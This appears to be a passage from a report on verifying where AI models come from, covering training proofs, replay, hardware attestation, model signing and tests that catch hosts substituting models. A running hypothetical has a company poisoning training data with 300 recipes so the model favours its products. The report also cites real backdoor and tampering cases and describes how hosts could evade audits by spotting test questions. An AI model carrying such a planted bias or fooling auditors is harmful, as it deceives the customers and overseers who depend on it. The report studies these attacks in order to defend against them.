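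Most of the savings come from proving only a sample of the training. Peigné and colleagues estimate that proving one complete step of a model with 405 billion weights would take seven hours on 1,024 chips and cost about $14,000. Proving all 100,000 steps would cost $1.4 billion, or 14 times the assumed training budget of $100 million. They suggest proving ten complete steps and many smaller pieces, for about $326,000.

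Earlier proofs replace a chip's rounded arithmetic with exact arithmetic, so they prove a slightly different computation from the one that produced the model. This design would check the rounding too, but only if the developer makes every calculation exactly repeatable. In the team's tests, which used eight chips and a model with 7 billion weights, making the calculations repeatable slowed training by 1.6 to 8.2%. Most figures for the design's other overheads are estimates.

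#### How small a change it could catch

The first intended use is to enforce limits on computing power, where cheating has to be large to be worthwhile. A developer that secretly trained on α times the declared amount of data would be caught by Q random checks of the inputs with probability

1 − α^(−Q)

The auditor needs two checks to have a 99% chance of catching a developer that used ten times the declared data, and 49 checks if the developer used 10% more than it declared. But Souly and colleagues created a backdoor in their largest models with documents that made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens. By the same formula, the auditor would need about 2.9 million checks to have the same chance of catching that much undeclared data.

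The chance of catching a developer that cheated also depends on how many steps it cheated in. If the auditor checks 1,000 of the 100,000 steps, a developer that cheated in 1% of them has about one chance in 23,000 of escaping detection, while one that cheated in a single step has a 99% chance. Peigné and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

#### What is still missing

The proposal is a blueprint, and the team lists thirteen unsolved problems. The riskiest is proving backpropagation, the calculation of how each weight should change. Nobody has produced such a proof using the chip's own arithmetic for a language model, even one with a million weights, and the whole design might have to change if it can't be done. The team thinks a working prototype could be ready within about 36 months, by mid-2029.

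The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or training spread over several data centres. It also excludes *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only part of the network for each token. Kimi K2 is one of these, so the design couldn't yet verify a training run like Kimi K2's. The basic version also doesn't prove where the starting weights came from, so someone could still use Snoogle's trick with the random numbers.

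Honest developers could also fail the checks. At the scale the team considers, faulty hardware might silently change a result 100 to 1,000 times during a training run, and an auditor cannot reliably distinguish such an error from tampering.

### Comparing the three methods

| | Replay | Zero-knowledge proof | Hardware attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | The verifier usually sees the data and weights | Hides data and weights | Hides data and weights if the chip's protection holds |
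| Cost | 1.3% of training plus the replay itself, or up to 19% more time with Training Witnesses | About 1,000 to 11,000 times the fine-tuning step | 11 to 36% extra in the fine-tuning system by Jin and colleagues |
| Trust required | The verifier must keep the data secret. With Training Witnesses, the trainer must be unable to break the checking program. | The cryptographic assumptions and the proof software | The chip's manufacturer, the protected software and the physical security of the machine |
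| Largest scale shown | Models with up to 2 billion weights | Single low-rank steps on 13 billion weights | Fine-tuning a model with 14 billion weights |

A bank that wants evidence today and doesn't need the data to stay completely secret would do best with replay. Attestation is faster than a zero-knowledge proof and has worked on larger jobs than replay, but it is least convincing when the trainer controls the building. Combining methods could work better than using any one alone. For example, Hallam could commit to its whole training run, and an auditor could repeat random parts of it on the auditor's own secure machines.

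### A perfect proof about data nobody has read

Like replaying the training, proving every step would not detect poison in the declared data, even if the proof took no compute to produce. Because the data are secret, the bank also couldn't search them for Hallam's 300 paprika recipes.

The training procedure might also be secret. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that proofs of training don't usually hide the procedure, because anyone can read it from the proof or the verification program. Peigné and colleagues hide it to protect trade secrets, so their auditor sees only its fingerprint. Without further claims about the data or procedure, such a proof shows only that the developer ran some unknown procedure on some unknown data.

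The proof would still be useful, because Hallam couldn't change the data later without being detected. If customers noticed the odd preference for Hallam's paprika, a court could order Hallam to produce the data, and anyone could check it against the fingerprint. If Hallam had removed the 300 recipes, the fingerprint wouldn't match. Hallam could still claim to have lost the data, so a contract would need to require it to keep a copy.

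#### An inspector who signs the data

Hallam could also let an inspector read the recipes privately. The inspector would sign the dataset's fingerprint, and a proof would show that the model had trained on exactly that dataset. Without the proof, Hallam could show the inspector one set of recipes and train on another. The assessors that Anthropic and OpenAI have let in could in principle do this for a closed model without revealing any of the data to the public.

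Namazi and colleagues adapted this idea for hospitals. An authority signs a dataset, and the developer proves that its model is tied to that dataset. Their method is fast because it doesn't prove every training step. They describe the guarantee as statistical evidence that the model couldn't have reached its final state without exposure to the approved data. That may satisfy a hospital that wants to know whether a model learned from its records. To rule out a backdoor, the bank would also need to know that the model had seen nothing else, which is harder to show without following the whole training run.

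The inspector may still miss poisoned data, as anyone reading an openly published dataset might, and fewer people are looking. Banerjee and Aarne recommend combining data inspections with model tests, so the inspector should have access to both the data and the model. The signed fingerprint would let later inspectors confirm that they were reading the same data.

Rival governments may not agree on any human inspector. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) suggests using a data centre that both sides have checked, where software can examine secret data and release only the result. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* likewise relies mainly on computers cut off from any outside network, with zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback if they become practical. Replay could run in such a facility with no more computation than usual, and without giving the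 data to the other side. Both sides would have to trust the building and the software, which might be easier than trusting each other.

#### Proving something about the data

Hallam could instead prove that its secret data have a particular property. A method by Akgül and colleagues lets a developer prove that it kept to limits on how much data came from each source. Peigné and colleagues suggest proving that a public classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, flags less than a certain share of the data. To save work, the proof would cover the classifier's results on only a random sample.

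This could show that a dataset contains little pornography, for instance. It is poorly suited to finding a backdoor, because a dataset could have far less than 0.1% suspicious text and still include 250 poisoned documents. To find one, Hallam would have to screen the whole dataset and prove that it had done so.

Proving that a model has screened all of its pretraining data would take too long to be practical. According to the survey by Xia and colleagues, proving that a model with 13 billion weights has processed a text takes about 0.39 seconds per token. At that rate, one chip would need about 74,000 years to prove that such a model had screened Olmo 3's 6 trillion tokens. Post-training data are more manageable. Assuming 1,000 tokens per example, 1,000 chips could complete the proof for Apertus 1.5's 3.7 million instruction examples in about 17 days.

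Like a published filter, a public classifier would also let Hallam rewrite the paprika recipes until it flagged none of them. An inspector who reads the data, or runs private screening software in a sealed data centre, doesn't have to tell Hallam what would look suspicious.

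## A chain of trust from training data to the model in use

The bank ultimately cares about the answers it will get, but each check so far covers only part of the process that produces them. A replay covers a training run and a signature covers a file, but neither covers the web pages used for training or the server that will run the model. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* proposes joining such checks so that each step provably starts from what the previous step produced. When it appeared in 2025, nobody had built such a pipeline from end to end.

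Fingerprints hold the chain together. If the training record ends with the fingerprint of certain weights, and the publisher's signature covers the same fingerprint, the bank knows that both concern the same model. A complete chain would need the following records:

| Link | What the record contains | Who signs | Who checks | What a valid record leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Sources, dates and fingerprints of the documents | The developer, and sometimes a document's author | Anyone with the data, or an inspector | Whether a document is poisoned |
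| Filtering | The filter, its settings, and fingerprints of what went in and came out | The developer or a chip | Someone who reruns the filter, or checks the chip's signature | Poison that the filter misses |
| Pretraining | Data order, code, settings, starting weights and checkpoints | The developer, a checking program or a chip | A verifier, by replay or proof | Poison in the declared data |
| Post-training | The same, plus the base model and any models that wrote or scored examples | The developer and its data suppliers | A verifier, though few methods cover reinforcement learning | Backdoors in those other models |
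| Release | Fingerprints of all the files | The publisher | Anyone who downloads them | How the developer made the model |
| Hosting | Fingerprints of the weights, server program and system prompt | The host's chip | The customer | Physical attacks on the chip, and backdoors in the model |
| Answer | The request, the response and a proof linking them to the weights | The host | The customer | Whether the answer is any good |

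A gap anywhere in the chain would let Hallam & Sons add its 300 paprika recipes without a record. It could have a flawless pretraining record and a signed release, but add the recipes during an undocumented week of post-training.

### Documents and filters

Some cameras already use the C2PA standard to sign each picture along with the time and place. If someone crops the picture, the camera's signature no longer matches. The editing software can sign the new version, but then the bank has to trust the software. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends these signed records to training datasets, models and their outputs, but the prankster's cinnamon recipes could carry valid signatures too.

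Filtering is harder to verify. According to the same framework, current pipelines aren't fully verifiable when a developer extracts and processes raw data. Outsiders can compare Olmo 3's larger pools of text with the tokens that the team chose from them, but a developer that keeps its data secret needs another method.

*Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) proposes running a public inspection program on a secret file inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip. The chip then signs a statement that this program, with these settings, reached this verdict about a file with this fingerprint. The bank can read the program without seeing the file. The prototype ran a security scanner on a Python script, but the design would accept other kinds of file, including model weights.

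A developer could run twenty such audits and show the bank only the one it passed. Imamura therefore advises customers to specify the audits they want instead of accepting whatever the developer offers.

### How to sign a model

The release is the easiest link to secure. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, adapted Sigstore, a system for signing open-source software. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the standard format that followed from the Open Source Security Foundation. With Sigstore, signing works like this:

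1. **Hash the files.** The software computes a fingerprint of every file in the model, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer. It puts the fingerprints in a single list, so nobody can swap one file without invalidating the whole list.
2. **Prove who is signing.** The publisher logs in, for example with a Google or Microsoft account. Sigstore issues a certificate that links this identity to a new signing key. The certificate typically expires after about ten minutes.
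3. **Sign.** The software signs the list and saves the signature in a separate file. The publisher no longer needs the key, so there is no long-lived secret to steal.
4. **Enter it in a public log.** Sigstore adds the signature and certificate to a log that anyone can read and that only ever grows. The publisher gets a proof of the entry.
5. **Check on download.** The customer's software recomputes the fingerprints, compares them with the list, and checks the signature, the log entry and the signer's identity.

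The standard also allows companies to use their own long-term keys and certificates instead of Sigstore. Signing Llama 3.1 405B, whose files total almost 2.3 terabytes, took 32 minutes on a large server, and nearly all of that time was spent on fingerprinting. Signing Gemma 2B took 1.4 seconds.

The customer has to know whose signature to expect. In the PoisonGPT case, a valid signature from "EleuterAI" would still have fooled anyone who overlooked the missing h.

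The log lets customers confirm that they have the same file as everyone else, not a version made just for them. It also lets publishers watch for signatures they didn't make, which matters because accounts do get stolen. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite a 2023 discovery of 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face. A thief who can log in as the publisher can still sign a bad model, but doing so leaves a public entry in the log.

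A signature also doesn't protect a model from changes made before it was signed. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry coalition on AI security, points out that an insider could alter a model between the end of training and its publication, and recommends signing the model at both points. Even that would not catch tampering during training. ByteDance fired an intern in 2024 for interfering with the training of its models, according to press reports that Meiklejohn and colleagues cite.

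### Who signs today

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to CoSAI. IBM signs its open-weight Granite models but calls the feature experimental. Google (2025) said it planned to build signing into the upload process of model-sharing sites, and Meiklejohn and colleagues worked on this with one such site, Kaggle.

Few other publishers seem to sign their models unless a site does it for them. Hugging Face has long offered an older kind of signature that requires publishers to manage their own keys. Studies from 2023 and 2024 found it on fewer than 2% of the site's models. Those studies predate the new standard, so the share of signed models may have risen since.

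The signature may also come from someone other than the developer. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* demonstrates the check with NVIDIA's certificate on Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta trained. A successful check shows that NVIDIA published these files, but the bank would also need Meta's signature or fingerprints to confirm that they match what Meta released. CoSAI proposes a chain of signatures, in which anyone who modifies a model signs the new version and refers back to the old one. If Cursor had done this for Composer 2, nobody would have needed to search for traces of Kimi.

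### Supply-chain levels and bills of materials

Software companies use a scale called SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) to grade how well a publisher can document the way it built a program. Level 1 of the build scale requires a record of the build. At level 2, a hosted build service produces and signs that record. At level 3, the service also isolates builds from one another and prevents the people who start them from accessing the signing key. Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest a rough translation for models, in which training is the build, the training code is the source code, and the data are among the components that go into the build.

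Level 3 would make it hard for one of Hallam's engineers to forge a training record, but it would offer less protection against forgery by Hallam itself if Hallam ran the build service.

A *bill of materials* lists what went into a product. Version 3.0 of SPDX, a widely used format for software, has fields for AI models and datasets. CoSAI recommends that publishers also sign claims about how they made a model and how it scored on tests. These claims are only as reliable as the signer. CoSAI argues that customers can stop trusting a signer they catch lying, but someone has to detect the lie first.

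Meiklejohn and colleagues would add a commitment to the training data. The developer could later prove that a particular document was or wasn't in the committed set, without revealing the other documents. If someone exposed the prankster's page, the bank could ask every supplier about it. Creating a commitment to 100 million entries took 96 seconds, and each proof took tens of microseconds.

As with the fingerprints in Training Witnesses, only an exact match counts, so a developer who removed a menu bar from the page before training could truthfully answer "no". Meiklejohn and colleagues also acknowledge that the commitment doesn't show that the developer trained on the committed data. Showing that requires a replay or a proof of training.

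### Testing the model behind a service

Suppose an assessor has tested a model and found nothing wrong. A customer who runs the signed files can be sure of using the same model, but a customer of a hosted service sees only the text it returns. The host could save money by using a smaller model, compressing the weights or cutting the time the model spends reasoning.

Some resellers probably substitute a different model for the one they advertise. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied unofficial services that sell access to models in countries where the developers don't offer it. They found that 187 research papers had used 17 such services. Of the 24 models they tested from three of the services, 11 failed an identity check and another three gave suspicious results. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official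 service and about 37% through the resellers. The identity check relies on patterns in the responses, so a failure is strong evidence of a switch but not proof.

#### With a copy of the weights

If the model is open-weight, a customer can compare the service with a local copy. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) takes one response from the service and many from the local copy for each prompt, then ranks the service's response among the local ones. If the service is running the same model as the local copy, every rank should be about equally common.

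The difficulty is that honest hosts use different settings, which also change the responses. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to separate the two effects. It scores each response by

z = Σ (s_t − H_t) / √(Σ σ_t²)

where s_t is how surprising the local model finds token t, H_t is how surprising it expects a token at that point to be, and σ_t² is the variance of that surprise. A response from the right model should usually score near zero.

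An unusual setting shifts all the scores together, so the test first adjusts the assumed *temperature*, which controls how random the model's choices are, until the scores balance around zero. It then counts the responses that still score above 3. A host that secretly sends some requests to another model should have more of these than the limit allows. The limit comes from running the same procedure on the local model under 16 to 19 plausible settings.

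With 200 requests, costing less than 16 cents, the test wrongly flagged each of 26 apparently honest hosts at most 6.9% of the time. The team then simulated hosts that answered 10% of requests with a different model. The test detected at least 69% of them in 13 of 16 combinations of model and settings. When the rank test from 2025 also had to tolerate all the honest variations, it detected none in the two settings where the team tried it.

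The test almost always missed one substitution, in which the previous release of Qwen, served by its own developer, replaced the current one in a quarter of the responses. Under ordinary user settings, the test detected it only 7% of the time.

#### Without the weights

Customers of a closed model need something else to compare with. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly ask a service to pick from a short list of numbers, letters or colours. Models differ in which options they pick most often, so the test compares the service's choices with those from a trusted service. It needs 250 requests, costs between 0.3 and 4.8 cents in the team's examples, and had high detection rates across 240 pairs of models. However, a different system prompt can cause the test to flag the right model.

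This could reveal whether a reseller's "Claude" behaves like Anthropic's. It can't reveal whether Anthropic's own service uses the model that an assessor tested, because that service is the standard of comparison. An assessor could record the model's favourites during testing so that customers could compare them later, but a mismatch might mean only that Anthropic had updated the system prompt.

None of these tests is much use against sabotage. A saboteur would substitute a backdoored copy that answers ordinary requests exactly like the original, so the statistics would look normal. A dishonest host could also try to recognise test questions and send only those to the real model.

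### Attested hosting and proofs for single answers

Attested hardware addresses the question more directly. Imamura sketches how it could work for a closed model:

1. An audit program tests the weights in protected hardware, and the chip signs the result together with the weights' fingerprint.
2. The host runs an open-source server program in another protected environment. The program computes the fingerprint of the weights it loads and includes it in the chip's attestation.
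3. The customer checks both signatures and compares the fingerprints.

The customer never sees the weights but can read the server's code, and so has reason to believe the fingerprint it reports. Imamura has not built this version, but the hardware is available. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the main processor and the AI chip can each attest to their part of the system. The slowdown is also small. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and almost none for one with 70 billion.

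The first step, the audit, matters as much as the others. Without it, Imamura notes, the customer learns only that something with a certain fingerprint is running. The owner of a machine can attack it physically, as TEE.fail demonstrated. Imamura suggests having a neutral party, such as a cloud provider, run the audit hardware. The same reasoning applies to hosting, because a developer that serves its model from its own data centre is not neutral.

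*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) does not rely on trusted chips. The host publishes a commitment to the weights, the hidden system prompt and the rule for choosing words. It can then attach to an individual response a proof that the committed model produced it. To save work, the proof covers a random sample of the computation. For a model with 600 million weights, producing a proof took seven and a half minutes on a single chip, and checking a proof of that size took about 10 milliseconds.

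By default, these proofs tolerate a host that skips or falsifies just under half of the computation, or replaces just under half of the words. They are still strict enough to discourage a host from switching to a cheaper model, which is their purpose. Lowering the limit to 10% would make proofs about 6.6 times as expensive. Even then, Hallam could run the committed model honestly and change one word in the recipe, from "paprika" to "Hallam's". Song explicitly excludes such small changes from the guarantee.

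### Models that write training data

Even a perfect record of one model's training would include other models, used to write examples, score responses, or filter web pages. Each of these has its own training history, which involves further models. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that Hugging Face hosts more than two million models and cites earlier work which found that the dependencies between models are often implicit and poorly tracked.

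Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a similar problem in ordinary software in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He imagined a compiler with two hidden tricks. When it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password. When it compiles a new version of itself, it adds both tricks again. The attacker can then delete the tricks from the compiler's source code. The source now looks clean, but every new compiler built from it with the infected compiler still has the backdoor. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

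David A. Wheeler published a reply in 2005, called *diverse double-compiling*. It needs the compiler's source code and a second, unrelated compiler:

1. Compile the source with the second compiler. This gives a working compiler, though its file differs from the suspect one because the two compilers translate programs differently.
2. Use the new compiler to compile the same source again.
3. Compare the result with what the suspect compiler produces from that source.

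Both compilers in the last comparison should follow the same instructions, so if the compiler is untampered and its builds are reproducible, the resulting files will be identical. If Thompson's tricks were present, the files would differ, unless the second compiler contained the same tricks. The second compiler can be slow and have many ordinary bugs, as long as it compiles this source correctly.

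#### Is there a version for models?

Comparing two independently written training programs could reveal tampering with the training software. If both programs follow the same exact arithmetic, they should produce the same weights from the same data. If the weights differ, someone may have tampered with one of the programs. OPEN-1B comes close to allowing this check, apart from its proprietary library.

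Wheeler's method doesn't carry over to models that write training data. Suppose Hallam's assistant learned from a million recipes written by another model. An auditor could have an unrelated model write a million recipes and train a second assistant on those. But the two models would write different recipes, so the assistants would differ even if nobody had done anything wrong. Unlike a compiler, whose source code determines the correct output, a model has no single correct goulash recipe to write.

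The auditor could still compare how the two assistants behave. If one praises Hallam and the other treats all spice merchants alike, the auditor has reason to examine the model that wrote the first assistant's recipes. This is a weaker test, because the auditor has to guess what to compare. The two models that wrote the recipes also have to be unrelated, which is hard to ensure when so many models descend from Qwen.

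A developer could record the fingerprint of each model that wrote examples, along with the prompts and random numbers, so that an auditor could generate the same text again. That would show which model wrote the text but not whether that model was clean. The developer could instead avoid having to check earlier models by using only text from before language models became common, but it would have to give up the model-written examples that much of today's post-training depends on.

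### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by then. It applies to open models too, even though the Act exempts many of them from other paperwork. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

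Developers use the Commission's template to report the approximate amount of each type of data, the names of large public datasets, and whether they used private datasets, their users' data or text generated by models. For web data, they must list the top 10% of domain names by amount of content collected, with a shorter list for small companies.

Copyright holders can use the summary to see whether a developer is likely to have used their work. It is much less useful for finding a backdoor. The prankster's small website would probably fall outside the top 10%, and an employee's 300 extra examples would be hidden within a broad category. The summary also contains no fingerprints, so nothing links it to a particular set of weights.

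Regulators can get somewhat more information. Under the EU's AI Act, many developers must keep technical documentation on where their data came from and how they selected it, and the EU's AI Office can ask to see it. The Act doesn't require them to let anyone replay the training. AB 2013, a California law passed in 2024, requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but not the data themselves.

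### Olmo, Kimi and Claude along the chain

Suppose the bank compares Olmo 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.2 link by link.

| Link | Olmo 3 (fully open) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open-weight) | Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Evidence: public pools of text | Trust in Moonshot | Trust in Anthropic |
| Filtering | Evidence: public code and results | Trust in Moonshot | Trust in Anthropic |
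| Pretraining | Evidence that nobody appears to have fully checked | Trust in Moonshot | Trust in Anthropic |
| Post-training | The same, plus trust in the models that wrote examples | Trust in Moonshot | Trust in Anthropic |
| Release | Evidence: public files | Evidence: public files | No public files |
| Hosting | Evidence if the bank runs it | Evidence if the bank runs it | Trust in the host |
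| Answer | Evidence if the bank runs it, otherwise a statistical test | Evidence if the bank runs it, otherwise a statistical test | A statistical test, for resellers only |

With Olmo 3, the bank can follow the evidence from the collected text to the model file on its own server. It still has to trust that the published data are complete, because nobody appears to have repeated the full training run, and that nobody planted anything in the data that readers have missed. It also has to trust the models that wrote some of the post-training examples, and the training of those models may be less open.

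From Kimi's release onward, the bank has evidence as good as Olmo's, because it can keep one copy of the model and check its fingerprint every morning to confirm that nothing has changed. For everything before the release, it has to rely on what Moonshot says.

With Claude, the bank relies on Anthropic and its cloud providers at every step. The METR staff inside Anthropic can't give the bank a way to confirm that the answers it receives come from the model they examined. Anthropic could provide one without publishing any weights. It could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, have assessors include the same fingerprint in their reports, and serve the model on hardware that attests that the weights in use match it.
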